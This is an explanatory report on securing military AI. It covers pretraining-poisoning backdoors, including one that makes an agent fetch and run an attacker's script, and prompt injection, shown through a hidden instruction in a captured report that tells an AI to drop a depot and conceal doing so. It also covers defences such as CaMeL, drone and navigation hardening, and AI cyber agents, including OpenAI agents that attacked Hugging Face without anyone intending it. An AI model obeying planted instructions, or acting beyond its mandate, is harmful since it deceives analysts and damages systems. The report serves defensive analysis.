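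ExecutiveGov's conclusion that 250 documents can open a backdoor in a language model "of any size" goes further than the evidence, because the largest model tested was far smaller than today's leading ones. Producing gibberish is also a crude behaviour, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to leak data. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted this early would survive later safety training. When they continued to train the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

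### From gibberish to commands

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) takes up both open questions. The researchers tried to plant a backdoor that would make an agent download a script from the attacker's website and run it. Because the attacker can rewrite the script at any time, one fixed command gives lasting control of the machine. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent was poison. They then gave each model three rounds of clean training, on example answers, on preferences between answers, and on command-line tasks.

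One version of the backdoor used a string of rare punctuation marks as its trigger, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other responded to any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths occur naturally on the target's own computers, so the attacker doesn't need to deliver anything. The table shows how often each trigger worked after all the clean training.

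| Model size (parameters) | File path with the company's name | Rare punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, so any single attempt would succeed less often. Without a trigger, the models produced the command in at most 0.06 percent of samples, and they scored as well on ordinary tests as unpoisoned models. The military equivalent of the file path might be the name of a headquarters or an exercise. A filter could not remove that name without making the system useless to the people involved.

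The attack needed many more poisoned documents than the gibberish attack did. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare-punctuation trigger worked on 1.4 percent of prompts. The full attack used about 500,000 documents, 200 times as many. The researchers expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable because the success rate rose with model size in their tests, but they tested no model larger than 4 billion parameters.

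*SilentCall* (2026) describes backdoors that make an agent take an action hidden from the user while giving the same answer as usual. Here too, whether the agent learned the backdoor depended on the number of poisoned examples. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent took the hidden action even without the trigger, which should make the backdoor easier to detect.

An attacker must also get the text into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers could feasibly do this through comment sections and other public discussion pages, which let strangers add text to websites that model makers already collect. At least one pro-Russian operation has tried something similar. ExecutiveGov cites research on the Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts that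 tried to get AI models to repeat Russian propaganda. It also cites follow-up work that found popular chatbots citing the network's sites. This method is cruder than a backdoor, and the chatbots may have found the sites through web search rather than training.

### Keeping poison out

In 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners, several of them foreign, advised organisations to verify where data came from as they collect it and to run quality checks, according to ExecutiveGov. The agencies also recommend digital signatures, which let a buyer confirm that a file is the one the supplier signed. The supplier computes a short fingerprint of the file, which changes if anyone alters a single character, and signs it with a secret key. Defense Opinion's *Securing Artificial Intelligence is Vital to New Command, Control Network* notes that the 2026 defence act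 requires the Pentagon to secure both its AI models and the data used to train them. In Small Wars Journal's *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026), US Army Reserve Captain Scott Pleasants wants suppliers to provide a verifiable chain of custody for both.

A signature shows that nobody has changed a file since the supplier signed it, but the file may already have contained planted content. The contractor in the tank example would have signed the triangles along with everything else. Provenance records work best for a few thousand labelled radar images from a known range, and worst for text from the public web, most of which has no accountable author.

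Filtering is the next defence. If a filter removes 99 percent of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through must plant 25,000. But this assumes that the filter stays the same and that the attacker does not write documents to evade it. Hu and colleagues found that their most effective poisoned documents were also the least conspicuous. When the documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note about a routine repair, the file-path trigger worked on 92.7 percent of prompts in the largest model. When they were sample conversations that acted out the attack, which are easier to filter, it worked on only 3.2 percent.

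Some poisoned training data contains nothing that a filter can detect. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer general questions briefly and with a positive attitude to the United Kingdom, then deleted every answer in which software could detect that attitude. The remaining answers looked harmless ("A software intermediary", for a question about a programming term), yet other models trained on them began to name the UK as their favourite country. The effect survived eleven defences, including one in which a language model that had been told exactly how the attack worked screened the data, and another in which a model paraphrased every answer. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes rewriting training text as a defence against poisoning, but the *Phantom Transfer* result suggests that this will not stop every attack.

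But a stranger on the web would struggle to use that method. In most of the tests, all of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, and the effect depended on the poisoned share, so 2,000 bad examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. A more likely attacker is a supplier that provides a whole dataset, or an agent working inside the supplier. Souly and colleagues likewise warn that model makers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate.

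### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

A buyer that can't inspect the training data can still test the model. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger that activates a backdoor, so Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that searches for it. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training data especially well, so the scanner prompts the model with the formatting markers of a chat and collects the fragments of training text it outputs. The scanner then tries pieces of that text as possible triggers. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output unusually predictable. The scanner often doesn't need an exact match, because part of a trigger can also activate the backdoor.

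Microsoft tested the scanner on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms. The scanner needs the model's parameters, so an armed force that rents a closed commercial model has to rely on the vendor to run the scan. It also works best when the trigger produces one fixed response, such as the download command in Hu and colleagues' experiment, rather than a slight bias in summaries about one country. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another method, which finds phrases close in meaning to the trigger without setting off the backdoor. Those phrases could help a human examiner search for the trigger, but they would not reveal it.

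Finding a backdoor doesn't remove it, and Anthropic showed in 2024 that backdoors can persist through safety training. *Be Kind, Rewrite* describes removing them from deployed models as an unsolved problem. The practical remedy is to replace the model, so a force needs a second model it has reason to trust. Pleasants adds that operational systems rarely use the published tools for detecting backdoors and altered inputs, though he offers no survey to support this.

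### Orders hidden in a captured document

Prompt injection does not require access to a model's training. Suppose soldiers capture a laptop, and an analyst asks an intelligence assistant to summarise a supply officer's report found on it and update the list of enemy depots. The report contains an instruction, in white letters on a white background, for any system reading the file to mark the depot at the railway junction as abandoned and leave the instruction out of the summary. If the model follows the instruction, the depot drops off the list and the analyst reads a summary that looks complete.

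SQL injection exploits a similar flaw in older software. An attacker types a database command into a web form that expects a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command first and then treat whatever the user typed only as a value. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why this defence does not work for language models. A model receives the developer's instructions, the analyst's request and the captured report as one stream of tokens and predicts what comes next. Developers can label the report as data, but the model receives the label as part of the same stream.

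David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully close the flaw. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a helper that someone with less authority can trick. He advises designers to limit the damage with ordinary software that restricts what the model can do. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

### What happens when attackers adapt

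*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences. Some were meant to block hidden instructions (prompt injection) and others to stop users from talking a model out of its limits. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. When the team tailored its attacks to each defence, it succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

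Two of the defences try to keep the model following the user's request, one by marking trusted text and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted material. A standard set of attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both defences. In a contest the team ran, more than 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second.

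The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not measure how much effort each attack took. If a classified assistant runs on a commercial model, an enemy who can't query the assistant can still practice attacks on the public version, and many of those that succeed may also work on the assistant.

*The Same Zero* (October 2026) gives more recent figures, but only for fixed attacks. The researchers ran 576 attack trials against each defence, using the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent doing office work encounters text planted to misdirect it. The agent ran on DeepSeek-chat, a Chinese commercial model.

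| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 86.6% |
| Stronger written instructions | 1.9% | 87.7% |
| The researchers' own checks on actions | 0.5% | 79.7% |
| Restricting the agent's tools in advance | 0.0% | 25.0% |

The last defence stopped every attack but left the agent unable to do most of its work. The researchers' own checks let three attacks through, all password changes. The researchers also found a gap in the code that checks where a message is going, which looked for a field called "recipient" although the benchmark's email tool uses "recipients". A programmer can correct that in minutes, which is an advantage of putting the defence in ordinary software. The low attack success rate for the undefended agent offers little reassurance, because success rates rose so much when Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks.

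### Separating the planner from the reader

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is designed to prevent harm even if a model follows hidden instructions. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of the steps needed. A second model reads the untrusted text, but it cannot use any tools and can only return values, such as a date or a summary. Ordinary software runs the program and, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains, checks each action against rules that take account of where the data came from.

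Suppose the analyst in the depot example asks only for a summary. The planner writes a program that opens the report, has the reader summarise it and saves the result. The hidden sentence reaches the reader, but the program has no step that changes the depot list, and the reader can't add one.

CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84 percent for an undefended system. Teams with competing designs measured much lower completion rates. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks when it enforced its security rules, which made many tasks impossible. Both teams had an interest in making CaMeL look restrictive, and SecureClaw's developers had to adapt the software to run their test.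 Still, two separate teams measured rates between 30 and 38 percent, so military buyers should test CaMeL on their own tasks before relying on the designers' figure.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) also applies the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the larger models kept up to 57 percent of their performance. The agents remained vulnerable to what the paper calls branch steering. If a legitimate program has two possible paths, a planted message can mislead the model that reads it into returning the value that selects the attacker's path. Suppose the analyst does ask for an update, and the program says to remove any depot that the report describes as empty. The enemy can then get a depot removed by planting a false statement in the report, because CaMeL blocks instructions hidden in a document but cannot ensure that the document is accurate.

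Least privilege, the practice of giving each part of a system only the permissions it needs, limits the harm further. David C recommends a simple version in which a model's permissions drop to those of any outside party whose content it reads. An assistant reading an enemy's laptop would then have no rights on the network, because the enemy has none. It could draft a summary for the analyst but could not edit a target list or send a message. He also advises developers to log failed attempts to use tools, since an attacker will usually need several tries and developers may spot the early ones.

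Running the model on an isolated network prevents some attacks. The backdoor in Hu and colleagues' experiment fails without an internet connection because it has to fetch a script, and so does an injected instruction to email secrets abroad. An instruction to leave a depot out of a summary still works, because it needs no connection. The captured report must enter the isolated network before anyone can analyse it there, and Defense Opinion notes that classified models sometimes benefit from data from untrusted networks. It recommends checkpoints between networks that treat all incoming content as suspect. Such a checkpoint can strip malicious code from a file, but a hidden instruction is much harder to recognise because it is ordinary text.

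### GenAI.mil and the dispute over commercial models

These weaknesses matter more as commercial models spread through the armed forces. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its portal for such models, in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. It added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government on 31 August 2026. MeriTalk reports that by then more than 1.7 million of the department's 3 million-plus personnel had used the portal.

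Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of large technology companies, considers such models a constant weakness. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), she and two co-authors argued that commercial models expose armed forces to attack through their public training data and supply chains. They concluded that it may be necessary to keep military systems entirely separate from commercial models. On this view, safeguards added after purchase come too late, because an enemy could have planted something before the Pentagon bought the model.

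The Pentagon's case for using commercial models rests on capability and speed. In DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, an unnamed official says the department wants to deploy new tools faster than its adversaries can adapt, and that using several suppliers avoids dependence on one. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) argues that the people who defend the country should have the best tools available. It lists everyday uses, such as summarising policy documents and drafting contracts, where a person can usually catch and correct a bad answer. A model built only for the military might also be exposed to planted content, because it would probably need a similar amount of text to match the commercial models, and most text on that scale comes from the public web.

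The safeguards claimed for GenAI.mil mainly protect what users type into it. OpenAI runs its version in authorised government cloud systems, keeps the data isolated there and does not use it to train its public or commercial models. All three products are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* notes that this includes controlled unclassified information. Classified versions, announced in May 2026, are to run on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*.

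Isolation of this kind reduces the risk that secrets will leak into a public chatbot, but it does nothing about poisoned training data and little about instructions planted in a document that a user uploads. OpenAI also mentions safeguards in the model and platform for "robustness and reliability" without saying what they are or how they perform under attack. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches new Gemini based AI platform* reported that when the portal opened, experts warned that prompt injection could enable espionage if an intruder had compromised accounts or workstations.

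Khlaaf's account of the route of attack is well supported. Hu and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, also conclude that an agent's security depends partly on where its training text came from. The likelihood of such an attack is much less certain, because the evidence comes from experimental models and not from a commercial model found to contain an enemy's backdoor. The risk also depends on the task. A poisoned model that drafts travel forms can do limited harm, while the same model inside Maven could affect which targets an officer sees. The Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting new commercial models leaves little time to look for a backdoor in either case.

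The Pentagon has labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in a dispute over contract terms that would rule out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. The dispute was not about planted data. In late August 2026 a federal district judge called the designation "illegal and baseless", DefenseScoop reports, although an appeals court has sided with the Pentagon.

### More sources, more exposure

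Drawing on more data makes a decision-support system more useful but also more exposed, as Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* points out. Armed forces control their own satellites and radars, but they increasingly combine data from them with commercial data and open sources, which an enemy can fill with forged documents and synthetic images. The article cites a false report that nearly led the US military to board a Chinese merchant ship, but does not claim that an enemy planted the report.

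Suppose each source has a 2 percent chance of containing a planted instruction, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is about 10 percent with five sources and 55 percent with forty. If a single model reads everything and can also act, one bad source may misdirect the whole system.

False information is different because extra sources can also expose it. If one report says the depot is empty but a satellite image shows trucks queuing outside, an analyst has a reason to look again. A system gets this benefit only if it reads each source separately and records which source supports each claim. A hidden instruction in the supply officer's report can then corrupt the summary of that report, but it can't change what the system reports about the satellite image.

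## Protecting the software and networks around the model

A target recogniser usually outputs only a number for each object, and a separate file translates the number into a word. If line 4 of that file reads "missile launcher" and line 5 reads "bus", an intruder who swaps the two lines makes every bus appear on the operator's screen as a launcher. Adversarial training would not help, because the model itself still works correctly. The intruder could also replace the model's parameters (weights), alter images before they reach the model, or change the coordinates in the order sent to the weapon.

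The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a report by a Washington think tank, argues that military AI has no fundamentally new kinds of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks. In its view only the consequences differ, because once an alliance depends on AI to see and decide, interference with the data, models or computers can stop it from acting. The argument is based on interviews, a workshop and scenarios. It applies well to the software around a model, which engineers have decades of experience defending. It applies less well to the model itself, because parameterised queries stop SQL injection but nobody has found an equivalent for prompt injection.

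### From the camera to the commander

Suppose a reconnaissance drone photographs a vehicle and its onboard image-recognition model labels it a launcher. The report travels by radio to a brigade's server and then to a classified network, where decision-support software proposes the vehicle to the commander as a target. An intruder could interfere at any point on this route.

The first defence is to check the drone's files before take-off. Engineers sign its program, weights and file of labels. A chip in the drone checks these signatures with a key stored in memory that nobody can rewrite, and blocks any file that fails. But older versions also have valid signatures, so an intruder could reinstall one to bring back a flaw that engineers have since repaired. To prevent this, the chip keeps a version number that can only go up. Secure hardware can also store the weights in encrypted form in case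 the enemy captures the drone. However, the processor has to decrypt the weights to use them, so a well-equipped laboratory may still recover them.

In flight, the drone attaches to each report a code computed from the message, a secret key and a running number. If someone changes the coordinates on the way, the code no longer matches, and the running number shows when an enemy has recorded an old report and sent it again. The code doesn't help if an intruder is already inside the drone's computer, because the computer will attach a valid code to a false report.

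Separating the brigade's networks limits how far an intruder can get. If the server that receives drone reports has no connection to the email system, a stolen email password does not give access to that server. A one-way gateway, or data diode, passes the reports to the classified network. It has a light source on the sending side, a light sensor on the receiving side, and no hardware for sending anything back, so secrets cannot leave by the same route. Because the sender gets no confirmation that a report arrived, it has to send each one several times or add spare data that the receiver can use to repair errors. The commander's order needs a separate path out, ideally one that passes only short messages in a fixed format.

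A harmful file can still enter through the gateway, and attackers often target the parser, the program that first reads it. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) estimates that parsing is involved in roughly 80 percent of the software vulnerabilities in the main public catalogue. DARPA's SafeDocs programme wrote unambiguous, machine-readable definitions of common file formats and used them to generate checkers that reject malformed files. These checkers would not stop prompt injection, which can work through a correctly formed file.

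The decision-support software needs its own checks. The US Army is testing a new command network called NGC2 with its 4th Infantry Division. Every application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it joins the network, and security teams keep scanning it while it is in use, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Code scans find known kinds of programming error, but they would not find a backdoor in a model's weights, because weights are numbers rather than code.

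Logging helps afterwards. A tamper-evident log stores a fingerprint with each record, computed as

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

where H is the function that makes the fingerprint and hₙ₋₁ is the fingerprint of the record before. Changing record 40 changes every later fingerprint, so an intruder would have to rewrite the rest of the log. A copy of the latest fingerprint on another machine would expose even that. With such a log, investigators can tell whether the model misread the image or someone changed the label later.

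Recovery means reinstalling signed copies from storage that no one can alter over the network. Staff also need to know when the intrusion began, because backups made after that date may contain the intruder's program. The brigade still has to pass reports in the meantime. The Atlantic Council recommends keeping secondary systems for this and rehearsing with them.

### Formal verification and HACMS

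All these defences depend on software, which has flaws too. Suppose a program copies each incoming message into 64 bytes of memory but never checks the message's length. A longer message overwrites the neighbouring memory, and an attacker can write the extra bytes so that the computer runs them as instructions. Testing may miss the flaw, because even a 64-byte message has 2⁵¹² (about 10¹⁵⁴) possible values, and a tester can try only a tiny share of them.

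Formal verification replaces those trials with a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. Here the specification would be

for every message m, W(m) ⊆ B

where W(m) is the set of memory locations that the program writes to when it receives m, and B is the 64 bytes set aside for it. Engineers prove the statement from the code and the rules of the programming language, and a computer checks every step. If the program lacks the length check, the proof fails.

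DARPA tried the method on aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) during the 2010s. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers developed their tools on a small quadcopter with open-source software. Engineers at Boeing then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. A red team of professional hackers attacked both aircraft before and after the changes.

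Before the changes, the red team took over both the quadcopter and the Little Bird. It entered the quadcopter through a flaw in its video camera and overwrote the encryption keys protecting the link to its ground station. The hackers could then fly the quadcopter back to their own base, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. The software was a single block, so access through the camera gave access to everything else. Boeing's engineers were confident that nobody could hack the Little Bird, but the red team quickly got into its computer system and from there into the flight controls.

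The researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code using formal methods and divided the software on its mission computer into partitions. A microkernel called seL4 enforces such divisions. A microkernel is a very small core that controls all access to a computer's memory and devices, and seL4's developers have proved that programs in different partitions cannot interfere with each other except through permitted channels.

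The red team then had six weeks to break into the modified Little Bird and failed. DARPA next gave the team access to the partition that ran the camera. The team could not get out of that partition or disrupt anything outside it, even when DARPA repeated the test in flight with two pilots on board. The pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

The camera test is better evidence than the six weeks of failed attacks, because it assumed that one defence had already failed and measured what the intruder could reach next. DARPA's statement that nobody has hacked the system since is weaker evidence, because DARPA ran the programme and few outsiders have had a chance to try. The researchers concentrated on verifying the most critical parts of the software rather than all of it, which works when isolating those parts is enough to keep the aircraft safe.

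DARPA has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. In April 2025 it claimed that they could prove the absence of exploitable flaws in nearly all present and future Pentagon systems. That seems optimistic given the drawbacks DARPA itself lists. The tools are less polished than ordinary ones, they require more time and money at the start, and few programmers know how to use them. Engineers must also repair a proof whenever they change the code it covers. PROVERS, a later DARPA programme, is developing tools to reduce this repair work and to help ordinary programmers write software that is easier to prove.

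### What a proof does not cover

To prove that an image recogniser is correct, engineers would need a specification such as "for every image that shows a tank, the output is *tank*". Nobody can write "shows a tank" as a condition on 150,000 brightness values, which is why engineers train a model instead. They can prove narrower statements, such as that the weights in memory match the signed file or that the label reaches the screen unchanged, but a computer verified in this way can still display a wrong label.

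Verification can still limit what the system does with the recogniser's output. If the recogniser runs in its own partition, a small verified program outside that partition can reject any target beyond the area the commander approved.

A proof also depends on its assumptions, including that the hardware works as described and that whoever holds a valid password or key is entitled to it. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese-backed hacking group, got into American telecommunications and utility networks using tools already installed there, which defenders expect to see in use. Similarly, an enemy who takes over a drone's ground station can send correctly formed commands that a verified flight computer will carry out. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes an attack that threatens drones protected only by HACMS-style isolation or only by run-time monitoring, which checks a drone's messages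 against rules as it flies.

### False satellite-navigation signals

False navigation signals also get past a verified flight computer, because the receiver processes them exactly as its designers intended. Each navigation satellite broadcasts its position and the time. The receiver measures how late each signal arrives and solves

ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c·b

for its own position x and its clock error b. Here ρᵢ is the apparent distance to satellite i, sᵢ is that satellite's position and c is the speed of light. The position has three coordinates, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

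The genuine signals are very weak when they reach the ground. A spoofer can broadcast imitations that match them at first, raise the power until the receiver follows the imitations, and then shift their timing. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so delaying one signal by a microsecond adds 300 metres to the apparent distance. In 2013, researchers from the University of Texas used this method to lead a yacht off course without triggering any alarm on board.

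Authenticated satellite signals make forgery harder. Since 2025, Europe's Galileo satellites have sent a code with their public navigation data and revealed its key shortly afterwards, too late for a forger to use it. An attacker can still record the genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay, because the code protects the data but not its time of arrival. The American military's M-code encrypts the ranging signal itself, so an enemy without the key cannot imitate it. But M-code requires special receivers and secret keys, which a force may not want to put on drones that the enemy will capture. Authentication also doesn't prevent jamming, which the Atlantic Council lists among the methods shaping combat in Ukraine.

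Inertial navigation needs no outside signal. Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure the drone's movements, and a computer adds them up to estimate its position, but small measurement errors accumulate. If an accelerometer is wrong by a constant amount a, the position error after t seconds is about ½at². With an error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, the drone is 18 metres off after one minute and 1.8 kilometres off after ten. Inertial sensors are more useful for checking satellite positions over short periods. If the satellite position jumps 300 metres in a second while the accelerometers show steady flight, the computer can reject the new position. A spoofer can evade this check by shifting the position slowly enough to stay within the inertial system's own error.

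Visual navigation corrects this drift by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images. It works badly over water, snow and fog, and an ordinary camera captures little at night. It also often relies on a learned model, which an enemy might deceive by altering landmarks. Using all three methods forces an enemy to make the false readings agree with each other, but it adds cameras, sensors and computing to an aircraft that may fly only once.

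### What a cheap drone can carry

The Atlantic Council expects the falling cost of warfare to make new protection difficult to add, because shielding and other hardening add cost and weight and shorten a drone's flight. Suppose an army has a million dollars for attack drones. At $500 each, it can buy 2,000, and if 30 percent reach their targets, it gets 600 hits. If inertial and visual navigation raise the price to $800, it can buy only 1,250, and 48 percent must get through to match that total. The better drone may easily exceed that rate against heavy spoofing. If the enemy has few transmitters, the army would do better with more of the $500 drones.

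Other measures cost almost nothing per drone. Checking a signature takes a fraction of a second on an ordinary processor, and each drone can carry keys that work for only one mission, so capturing one does not expose the rest of the fleet. Designers can also keep the most valuable models off disposable aircraft, which limits what the enemy gains from the drones the army expects to lose.

### AI agents on both sides

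AI is reducing the work needed to find software flaws and to exploit them. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the competing systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. A month later, hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude to direct freely available hacking tools against many organisations. They broke into several networks with little human help, even though Claude made reasoning mistakes.

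During a test in July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wayne Sok, who manages the US Army's defensive cyber products, called the incident a "reality check" because nobody had intended it, whereas an enemy's agents would attack on purpose. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* quotes him in its account of Project Griffin, the Army's attempt to build agents that respond to intrusions.

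The Army already has an AI system for detecting malicious activity on networks. Army Cyber Command developed the system, Panoptic Junction, after its commander ordered a shift to automation in spring 2023. According to the U.S. Army's *Forging the Future*, the system learns how a network is built and looks for the network's most vulnerable points. Brandon Pugh, principal cyber adviser to the Army secretary, says it detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90 percent, according to The Vanguard USA's summary of other outlets' coverage. Pugh is promoting the system, and the figure is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate.

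The value of a 90 percent detection rate also depends on whether it applies to whole attacks or individual steps. If the system catches 90 percent of whole attacks, each independently of the others, an enemy who launches 50 has a 99.5 percent chance of getting at least one through. If it catches 90 percent of steps and an intruder needs five, only one attack in 100,000 goes entirely unnoticed, assuming each step is detected independently. In practice the share is probably higher, because a method that hides one step often hides the next.

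Griffin grew out of two exercises with industry. In April 2026, executives from companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI worked through an imaginary Indo-Pacific crisis with constant cyber attacks, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). The Army then asked companies for a system that takes in data from its network sensors and acts on threats too fast for human analysts. It would start with seven kinds of response, from a temporary firewall block to repairing a flaw. Administrators would set the confidence threshold for each level of response. They would also have a complete record of the system's actions, a switch to stop pending actions within seconds and a way to undo its commands.

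The undo function matters because an enemy could trick the agents into damaging the network they defend. For example, an intruder might make an attack appear to come from a headquarters so that the agents cut that headquarters off. Intruders could also try prompt injection through text that ends up in the network logs, such as file names. Sok told companies that if the agents are vulnerable, they "just made it worse". He also worried about the cost of running models priced by the token.

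The Vanguard USA reports that the request drew 108 submissions and that in October the Army planned to award two contracts within days. Army Cyber Command has trained agents in an isolated test network and gradually let them work on the Army's part of the Pentagon network, where people check their work. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, says that none has strayed so far. In August he told an Army technology conference that people still bore all the risk and that no agent had been allowed to accept risk by itself, according to DefenseScoop.

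### Whether attackers or defenders gain

An attacker needs only one flaw, and AI makes each attempt easier. Repairs can help attackers, who can use a model to compare the old and new versions of a program, identify the flaw that was fixed and attack any machine that still runs the old version. Many weapons run old software that their owners seldom update. Defenders normally have the advantage of seeing their own source code, but DARPA says foreign states have stolen source code for some of the most sensitive American military systems.

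Defenders may have the advantage because they can run the same tools before releasing a program, and each repair removes the flaw for every attacker. A stable program also contains a limited number of flaws. AI may also make formal verification practical by writing the proofs. If the model makes up a faulty proof, the proof checker rejects it, but people still have to write the right specification.

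How long an army stays exposed to a known software flaw depends heavily on how fast repairs reach equipment in the field. Suppose attackers need ten days to build an attack from a newly released repair, and the army needs 90 days to install that repair everywhere. The army is exposed for 80 days. If AI cuts the attackers' work to one day, exposure rises to 89 days. If the army also cuts installation to nine days, exposure falls to eight. Defenders will probably gain in the long run where they can update or verify software quickly, but attackers will probably keep the advantage against old weapons that need months of testing before each update.

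### What American law requires

The Pentagon's main duties on AI security come from the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law, which took effect on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) required a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. The policy must address prompt injection, model theft, tampering, supply-chain attacks and "model serialization attacks", in which a model's file contains code that runs when someone opens it. The Pentagon also had to review its existing practices and report to Congress by 31 August 2026. It is unclear whether it met either deadline. The September rules on AI-written code cover only a small part of these requirements.

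*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon buys, including its weights and training data. The Pentagon must write the framework into its contract rules, with the strictest protection for the most capable systems. But the section sets no deadline for the framework, only for a progress update after 180 days, and it directs the secretary to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Another section of the act requires the Pentagon to add AI to its annual cybersecurity training by 18 December 2026.

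Congress has not yet agreed on the 2027 act. The House version, passed on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House Armed Services Committee's May draft, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would protect people who report problems in good faith from retaliation. For the most serious problems, it would also require the Pentagon to confirm that a remedy was in place before continuing to use the system.

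The same draft would write into law the aim of deploying new models within 30 days, but would add adversarial testing and supply chain checks. It would also extend the Pentagon's autonomy rules to software that recommends or "materially" influences decisions to use force, which would cover systems like Maven. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Senate committee's version calls for security standards for AI agents and a central repository of incidents.

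The full Senate never debated its version, partly because Democrats objected to the military action against Iran. Staff from both chambers began working on a compromise in September (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026). On 3 December, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards a vote on a package that may include the act (Richman, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, 2026). Negotiators had not yet released the text, so the AI provisions could still change or be dropped.

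## What intuition and judgement mean in command

No defence fully protects military AI from attack, so armed forces also rely on people to notice when a machine is wrong. Many officers say that a commander's intuition and judgement give an advantage no machine can have. That claim conflates four different things, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

### Four things in one claim

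Suppose a brigade commander must decide whether to cross a river tonight. She looks at drone pictures of the far bank and senses within seconds that it is too quiet. Psychologists call this intuition, meaning fast recognition learned from experience. She then makes a judgement about aims and acceptable risk when she decides that holding the far bank by morning is worth perhaps fifty casualties. She uses creativity to surprise the enemy, having her engineers bridge a marsh that the enemy thinks is impassable. She also bears responsibility, because she must answer to her superiors, and possibly to a court, if the crossing fails.

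Recognition and creativity are skills, and a machine could in principle match them. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players, helped by a move that commentators at first took for a mistake. Unlike war, Go has fixed rules, so it is unclear how far such inventiveness would carry over to command.

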